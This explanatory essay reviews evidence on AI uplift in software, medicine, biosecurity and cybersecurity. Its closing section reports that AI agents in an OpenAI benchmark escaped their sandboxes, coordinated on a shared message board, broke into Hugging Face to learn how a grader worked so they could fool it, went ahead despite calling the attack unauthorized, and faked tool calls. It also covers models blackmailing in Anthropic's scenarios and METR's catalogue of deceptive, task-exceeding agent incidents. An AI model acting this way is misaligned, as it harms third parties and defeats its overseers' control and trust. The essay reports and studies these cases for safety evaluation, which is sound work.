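Since many developers now refuse to work without AI, METR has tried comparing one model with another. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model (training it further). Participants were randomly assigned to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

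In this design, participants don't have to give up AI and can't hold back tasks, which removes the main faults of the second trial. But the result applies to one task with an easily measured outcome, and there is no baseline without AI. Fable 5 makes people 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI if Opus 4.6 doubles their speed on this task, but only 1.4 times as fast if Opus 4.6 slows them to 80% of their normal speed.

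More recently, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls that they were working up to 12 times as fast. METR considers those polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

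The estimate is about progress in AI research, and programming is only part of that research. Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimate still suggests that the acceleration is real, but much smaller than the highest claims from the people doing the work.

The 19% slowdown was a sound result about the tools of early 2025, but it should no longer be used to describe current ones. It is well established that AI greatly increases the amount of code people write, and that the increase in what reaches users is smaller. It remains unclear how much time AI now saves an experienced developer on a mature project she knows well. The second trial's estimates are compatible with anything from a slight slowdown to a time saving of more than a third, even before correcting for the tasks that developers withheld.

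METR has considered shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that developers would accept working without AI. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. The second design would give developers less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of those who rely on AI would refuse to join. Such trials may also become more expensive as AI improves, because METR would have to pay developers for the extra hours they spend working without AI.

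## Do medical test scores predict results with patients?

AI has increased the amount of code programmers write much more than the amount of software they release, and medicine may have a similar gap between models' test scores and patients' results. Language models now often outscore physicians on examination questions and written cases. Optimists expect this to lead to better care, especially where doctors are scarce. Sceptics expect much of the benefit to disappear when a worried person has to describe symptoms to a chatbot, or a busy clinician has to decide whether to take its advice.

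People who build medical AI accept that some of the performance models show on tests is lost when they are used with patients. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the main obstacle is now putting models to use rather than their quality. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where the loss happens and whether better tools and working habits can prevent it.

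AI advice helps a patient only if the model receives the right facts and interprets them correctly, someone understands the advice and acts on it, and the action improves the patient's health. A written exam tests only the interpretation, because the question supplies the facts and nobody has to understand or act on the answer.

Two older systems, neither of them a language model, did well in early tests but later failed in different ways. In 2020, Google researchers reported that a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina had been very accurate in the laboratory, but in Thai clinics it rejected many of the nurses' photographs, often because of poor lighting. The Epic sepsis model, which warns hospital staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection, had done well in internal tests. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a 2021 external validation, in which outside researchers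 tested the model on other patients and found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients. Alerts on a random 18% of patients would have missed 82% of cases, so the model did better than chance, but not by enough to rely on.

### When the public asks a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a model's knowledge reaches an ordinary user. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK to say what might be wrong and what they would do about it, such as calling their doctor or going to hospital. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they liked, such as a search engine.

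| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Even when tested alone, the models chose the right action only a little more than half the time, so their knowledge of conditions made them seem more useful than they were. The action usually matters more to a patient than the diagnosis, since someone who mistakes a brain haemorrhage for meningitis but calls an ambulance has still chosen the right action.

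Bean, Rocher and colleagues explain in the press release *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) that people often didn't know what information the model needed. Small differences in wording, such as whether someone wrote that a headache had come on "suddenly", could also greatly change its answer. The replies mixed good and bad advice, which people struggled to tell apart. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) adds that the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that both the models and the users made mistakes.

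Losses like these multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person mentions the decisive details 60% of the time, that the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and that the person picks it out from the other suggestions 60% of the time. The person ends up with the right condition in 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 34% of cases. A model that always named the right condition when given the details would raise that only to 36%. A chatbot that asked enough questions to get the details 90% of the time would raise it to 51%, even if its accuracy stayed at 95%.

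Bean and colleagues could not predict the failures with multiple-choice benchmarks or with language models that played the user. The simulated users probably failed as predictors because language models make unusually good patients. They write clearly, keep track of the whole scenario and can judge which of several suggestions fits. A person may leave out the word "suddenly" because they don't know it matters. Nubank's simulated customers also differed from real ones, often writing messages of a length that real customers rarely write.

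Researchers could test this explanation by giving the chatbot real people's opening messages and having simulated users continue the conversation. If accuracy fell close to the level seen with real users, most of the loss would come from what people say at the start. If accuracy stayed high, the loss would come from how people later answer the chatbot's questions or interpret its advice.

The participants were acting out scenarios, so this was a controlled trial with real users but not real patients. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels and can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. But that person may also be frightened or in pain, and can't copy from a doctor's description of the problem. Real patients could therefore do better or worse than the participants. The three models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be better at asking for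 missing details.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial closer to patients' real needs, in which people used the Google Health app to prepare for an upcoming appointment. The trial compared structured AI agents with a chatbot given minimal instructions. Everyone in that comparison had AI, so it can show whether the structure helps, but not whether patients prepare better with AI than without it.

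### A tool that checks the clinician

In a clinic, a trained person can give the AI the facts and judge its advice. Korom and colleagues studied AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, provide most of the care there. AI Consult reads their notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible danger, and the clinician must acknowledge the alert before continuing but may then ignore it.

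From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics had the tool. Random assignment in working clinics makes the study both a controlled trial and a field test. It compares 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 clinicians without it. (The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579.) OpenAI, whose GPT-4o powered the tool, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 physicians who rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The raters did not know that the study concerned a tool or which clinicians had it.

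| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction afterwards | Errors avoided per 100 visits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% | 8.8 |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 7.2 |

Chance could explain the first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors. The later figures are more convincing, but they imply that raters found a treatment error in nearly half of the visits even with the tool. Errors this common must include many that do patients little harm.

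Penda had to change a lot before clinicians acted on the advice. Clinicians had to click a button to open an earlier version, which was used in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the new one run automatically. During the first month, engineers also had to cut its response time to about three seconds and adjust its prompts so that it stopped recommending tests the clinics didn't offer.

Clinicians with the tool still finished 35–40% of visits with an unresolved red alert, about as often as colleagues for whom it ran silently in the background. Penda then appointed coaches in each clinic, showed clinicians how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with others', and taught them to write notes during the visit rather than after the patient had left for the pharmacy, as some had been doing. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

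The larger effect after the first month supports the view that better working habits can recover some of the performance lost between tests and patient care. However, Penda did not assign the coaching at random, so nobody can separate its effect from that of faster software and more practice. Visits were also longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

Error ratings are a surrogate for the outcomes patients care about. The raters saw only the clinicians' notes, and the tool encouraged longer notes. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer could receive a worse rating than one whom the tool had reminded to record it, although both patients got the same care. This could especially inflate the measured improvement in history-taking. A wrong drug in the notes is more likely than a missing answer to reflect the care the patient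 received.

Patients' own reports were less conclusive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily produce that difference, and about 60% of patients did not answer. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a poor guide to quality. Patients who had received a drug that the raters considered inappropriate were less likely to do so (7.9%, against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

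The advice may also do harm. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examines 1,469 records from mid-2024 at 16 Kenyan clinics that appear to be Penda's. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the records, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In another 118 records, a risk mentioned in the clinician's original notes was missing from the final version. Penda's team had audited 100 cases from the early version of AI Consult and found nothing unsafe. If 7.8% of cases contained harmful advice, as the physicians found, an audit of 100 cases would find none only about once in 3,000 tries. The two reviews probably used different standards or looked at different stages of the software.

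### Following patients for two weeks

Four days after the OpenAI-funded study ended, a trial that measured patients' health directly began at Penda. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The researchers lost track of only 90 patients.

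Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither the unadjusted nor the adjusted comparison shows a clear effect.

The direction can change because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% of the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool lowers failures from 1.3% to 1% at an easy clinic and from 3.9% to 3% at a hard one. If three quarters of the tool group but only a quarter of the other patients attend the hard clinic, the overall failure rate is 2.5% with the tool and 1.95% without it. The tool then looks harmful overall although it helps at both clinics. Adjusting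 for this is reasonable, but a result that changes direction when adjusted needs a larger trial to confirm it.

The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was an optimistic target. If the tool reduced failures by 13%, as Korom and colleagues found for treatment errors, the rate would fall from 2% to 1.74%. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 130,000 patients, under the trial's assumptions about how much patients of the same clinician resemble each other. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations that also point to more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

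A rough calculation from the trial's adjusted result favours no effect over a halving by about 8.5 to 1, and a 13% reduction over no effect by about 2.5 to 1. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence against a large benefit and no evidence against a modest one.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that researchers can trace some measures more clearly to the AI, while others, such as deaths, are more meaningful but have many other causes. In the Penda trial, for example, reviewers of 2,000 visits found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans with the tool, but the trial found no difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly. The University of Birmingham's headline was *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, while the paper's abstract concludes that the tool "did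 not reduce treatment failure".

Some of the benefit again seems to have been lost because clinicians often didn't fully follow the advice. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red-alert messages to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to see its effect under ordinary conditions. A trial with the kind of coaching Penda used earlier might have found a larger effect.

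The comparison may also have understated the tool's benefit, because some clinicians in the control group had probably used it for weeks in the earlier study. Korom and colleagues had found that its users learnt to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared, and the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If those habits lasted, the control group was already benefiting from the tool.

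A clinician at Penda told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed a baby's heart defect without the tool checking her work. Her account is good evidence that the tool can help in an individual case. It is also compatible with the trial's result, because five such cases among the roughly 4,700 patients in the tool group would change the failure rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

Trials that follow patients are still uncommon. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies, of which eight reported effects on clinicians and five on patients.

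### From the model to the patient

The studies differ in how much of the path from a model's knowledge to a patient's health they tested.

| Evidence | Who supplied the facts | Who acted on the advice | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations and written cases | The question's author | Nobody | Correct answers |
| Google's eye screening in Thailand | Nurses with a camera | Clinic staff | How the system worked in clinics |
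| Validation of Epic's sepsis model | Hospital records | Not tested | Whether alerts matched cases |
| Bean and colleagues | The public, from a scenario | The same people, on paper | Conditions named and actions chosen |
| Korom and colleagues | Clinicians | Clinicians | Errors in notes, and some patients' reports |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinicians | Clinicians | Treatment failures within 14 days |

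The sceptics are right that a high exam score is weak evidence of how well a member of the public will do with the same model. The optimists have good evidence that a tool built into clinicians' work can improve what clinicians write down and probably what they decide, but no clear evidence yet that patients recover more often. None of these studies followed people who fell ill, asked a chatbot at home and acted on its answer, so the best evidence here about that use is what people say they would do about somebody else's symptoms.

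## How is a danger measured when a true field test would be unacceptable?

A medical trial can give some clinicians an AI tool and count how many of their patients fail to recover. The equivalent trial for biological weapons would give AI to some would-be attackers and count the outbreaks. Nobody may run that trial, so evaluators use safer substitutes. They ask the model experts' questions, have people write answers and plans at a computer, or have novices do harmless laboratory work. Each substitute covers more of what an attacker would have to do than the one before, but even the laboratory work stops far short of an attack.

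Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is one small step on a long path to an attack. An attacker would still need materials, a working weapon and a way to release it. She says the risk along the whole path is "really hard to test", so evaluators rely on snapshots.

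People disagree about what the snapshots mean. Brent and McKelvey concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Early sceptics thought models offered nothing a search engine didn't. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, replies in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting a complete answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing.

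### Questions written by virologists

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, measures the ability to work out what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. It excludes explicitly hazardous material. For each question, the test-taker must pick out all the true statements from several. Experts averaged 22%, and OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of them on questions from their own specialties. By 2026 the latest models scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

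Scores for different models are not always comparable. Reflection AI tested its Beam model only on the 107 questions that don't need images, out of 279 by its count. (Hindustan Times gives a total of 322.)

The test measures knowledge that matters for misuse but, like a medical exam, doesn't measure whether someone can gather the facts or act on the answer. A researcher who helped run the laboratory trial described below explains in a post for METR (2026) that companies could help rule out a risk by showing that their models did worse than experts. Models now do better than experts, so their scores no longer help rule out the risk, but a high score doesn't show that a novice could do anything dangerous.

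### Answers and plans written at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could get this knowledge out of the models. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions from the virology test and similar sets, sometimes with several AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, mostly did one longer computing task each.

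Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold. The study reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, which was higher than the experts' score, and novices without it scored 5.1%.

The test's design produces much of this gain, because a novice can copy a model's answer without understanding it. On most of the question sets, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices with AI. The study is good evidence that novices can get expert answers, but it doesn't show that they could use them in a laboratory.

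AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where people scored 53% with it and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they think this removed the need to search for information. This explanation would fit Götting's argument, although a missing instruction and some refusals by the models make the result less reliable.

The study also claims that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty with the models' safeguards. The researchers found only that these participants gave no sign of difficulty, which could also mean that many of the questions never triggered a safeguard.

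Planning exercises come closer to misuse. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, led by researchers at Amazon, in which 527 non-experts were asked to play an attacker and write a plan. Some had an unreleased model and others had only a search engine. About 140 worked on biology, and the rest on chemical, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which ones were written with AI.

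The researchers called an uplift "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant, covered at least 10% of the rating scale, and appeared both when people used AI from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Of the scenarios tested, including biology, only the radiological one met all three criteria. Amazon changed the model's training and filters in response, and reports that the model then passed a second test.

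This rule reduces false alarms, but it can miss a gain that is smaller or appears in only one of the two situations. The ratings also cannot be checked. If specialists give a plan a 7% chance of working, nobody can carry out a hundred such plans to see whether seven succeed. Gupta and colleagues regard this as an unavoidable limit of the research.

Earlier planning exercises were much smaller. In a RAND exercise using models from summer 2023, 15 teams produced plans of similar quality with and without AI. Anthropic's trials found a notable uplift, and Zhang and colleagues report that this result contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety measures in 2025.

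### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who spent up to eight weeks trying to do the laboratory work themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' biological safety filters off.

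Nobody taught the participants any techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks, which used a harmless virus to model part of how a virus is made. The people who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. The table shows the success rates from the paper and from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

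| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Forecasters had expected much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 27% would finish the core tasks with AI and 12% without it. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 40% with AI and 30% without it.

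Sceptics can point out that models that outscored virologists did not help novices finish the work. Their critics can answer that the trial had too little statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. They calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

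Nine people finished the core tasks, and four of them had AI. About half of the finishers should have had AI if it made no difference, and about two thirds if it doubled a person's chance of finishing. The table gives the probability that exactly four of the nine finishers had AI under each assumption. This is a rough calculation that treats the finishers as independent.

| Effect of AI on the chance of finishing | Expected share of finishers with AI | Probability of 4 out of 9 | Result favours "no effect" by |
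|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 24% | – |
| Doubles it | 67% | 10% | 2.4 to 1 |
| Triples it | 75% | 4% | 6.5 to 1 |
| Multiplies it by five | 84% | 0.7% | 33 to 1 |

The trial is therefore strong evidence against a fivefold effect but only weak evidence against a doubling. The median forecasts imply that AI would multiply success by 2.25. The result counts against that ratio by only about 3 to 1, even though the 27% forecast was far too high.

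Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate is only suggestive, because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The group with AI also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

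The most likely explanation is a modest benefit, and if so, both sides are partly right. Even the top of the interval is below the 3.4-fold gain on the computer tasks, so moving to the laboratory probably reduced the benefit. But a 1.4-fold effect could matter if many people tried, and the main comparison could not have detected it.

### Poor advice or unskilled hands

How much newer models would help novices depends on why so few succeeded. If they failed because they lacked manual skill, better answers would help only a little. If they failed because the models gave bad advice, the benefit could grow as the models improve. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people needed to see the techniques.

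In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the answer in the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a part of the DNA task in which participants choose what to combine and how, which needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 participants as requesting the right materials, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong ones and used them. Only 29 participants made choices that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

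The success rate in the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The 41% is an upper estimate because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. The models often gave wrong advice, especially in response to poorly worded questions, which novices are likely to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but nobody has yet measured it in a laboratory.

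The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. But they had only 39 four-hour sessions and could not ask other people for help. They may also have been slow to learn how to use the models. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, for instance, although uploading more images did not predict success at growing cells. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

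### Deciding before the evidence is in

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions before they had a clear result, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training to develop biological weapons. OpenAI's precautionary "High" rating in biology meant that the company would apply the safeguards for that level of danger without proof that a model had reached it.

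The size of the possible harm can justify this. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to the probability of one, the expected damage would rise by 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. METR says that safeguards take months to build, so a developer that starts building them only after a trial has found a danger will be late.

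However, the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction if a remote possibility of harm were enough, and safeguards also block legitimate scientific questions. A developer should therefore say in advance what result would lead it to lower a rating. Others should not cite the rating as further evidence of danger, because it partly reflects benchmark scores they may already have counted.

Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The company found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The laboratory trial can't confirm or refute either conclusion, because it tested only novices. A trial with expert teams would be harder to run, because they are harder to recruit and success at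 new research is harder to define.

If a later trial finds a problem, developers can tighten the safeguards on a model they host, but not on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Guerra's team found that open-weight models were nearly as capable as the best hosted ones and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. The case for testing before release is therefore stronger for open-weight models.

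Trials are slow, though. Four new frontier models came out while this one was running, and no laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The programmer trials also became outdated quickly, as does medical research. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint.

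METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers apply to every model. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took more than a year for a team of four. Finding people to run such trials may be harder than paying for them. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of government money, and one of its two aims is to make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

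The first result changed the forecasts only slightly. When Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again, 26 had lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 had kept it and nine had raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters said they would change their estimates more if a repeat with 2026 models found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median would then rise to 0.7%.

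They don't expect such a clear result, though. Their median forecast is that 7% of the group with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat, which a trial of the same size could hardly distinguish from no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as in the first trial. A smaller trial could still be informative if its organisers decided in advance to measure how far each person got, instead of relying on how many finished.

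## Have real incidents confirmed laboratory warnings about cyber attacks and unauthorised actions?

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during hacking tests that were meant to stay inside simulations. These accidents bear on two older disputes. One is whether a model that does well at simulated hacking could attack a real organisation. The other is whether agents will knowingly do harmful things that nobody asked for, as they had in laboratory scenarios that critics called contrived.

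### A practice network without defenders

Evaluators often test hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each challenge tests a narrow skill, but an attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI, the UK institute that ran the sabotage scenarios, built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent can attempt a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

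Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a network with industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the failure is little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment.

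According to AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, and the second range in 3 of 10. The improvement on the first range could be luck, since two versions that each had a 45% chance of success per attempt would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. Finishing the second range is better evidence of progress, because no model had done it before.

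The ranges are easier to attack than many real networks because the agent starts with network access, nobody is watching for intruders, and the agent is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### Attacks on real targets

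There was already some evidence from real targets. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, though people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude's reports of what it had found were sometimes false. The campaign supports the claim that AI can do much of the work in a real attack that people direct, but it can't show how often such attacks succeed, because Anthropic knows only about the attackers it catches. Anthropic also didn't name the victims, which made its account hard for outsiders to check.

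The makers of the software under test can check whether the flaws an AI reports are real. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 searched the code of the Firefox browser for security flaws. Mozilla, which maintains Firefox, confirmed and fixed a number of them and rated some highly severe. Mozilla's judgement is good evidence that the flaws were real, since false alarms would have wasted its engineers' time. But finding a flaw is an early step in an attack, and Claude could rarely turn the flaws it found into working attacks at the time.

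In July 2026, AI agents carried out a complete attack on a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the company's systems. They used previously unknown flaws, ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another, unnamed service.

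This goes further than AISI's conclusion in April, because the agents had to find their own way in and the target was a working company that could respond. It is still unclear how well they would do against a determined defence. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, about two days after the main break-in began. By then a large share of the agents had stopped running, for reasons investigators could not determine.

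The agents also had help from one another, which AISI's ranges don't provide. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. A range that tests one agent at a time may therefore understate the danger, although its lack of defenders may also lead it to overstate the danger.

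A network without active defenders may be fairly realistic for some organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models broke into three organisations during tests, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had reached two of the three by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

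### Scenarios that critics called contrived

The dispute about behaviour also began with simulations. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which models from several developers worked as email agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and many models tried to blackmail him. Critics said the researchers had given the models a harmful option and few alternatives. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial and said it knew of no real cases.

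By June 2026, METR had collected 44 incidents in which agents took actions clearly against the user's intention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the objection to Anthropic's scenarios doesn't apply to these incidents. Eighteen came from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that reported them anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24 happened during real use.

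In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent went beyond its task and was deceptive in some way. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. (Agents with unsolved tasks may also have run for longer, which would have given them more time to find the board.)

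The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without completing the tasks. But they had read about the benchmark online and believed a grader would check how they got each flag. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks days earlier by submitting the flags they already had.

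Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but went ahead. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated over harming real infrastructure, then continued when a fellow agent posted its approval. A few refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own work. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts investigators examined contain faked tool calls. The faked calls the investigators noticed were small tests, and they found no sign that an agent had managed to rewrite its past record.

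The investigation also had limits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Because there was far too much text for three people to read, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although it was one of the models in the attack. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it read about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* complained that OpenAI had imposed "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken full credit for an independent investigation.

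These limits cast more doubt on the account of the agents' motives than on the break-in itself, because Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

### Real systems mistaken for simulations

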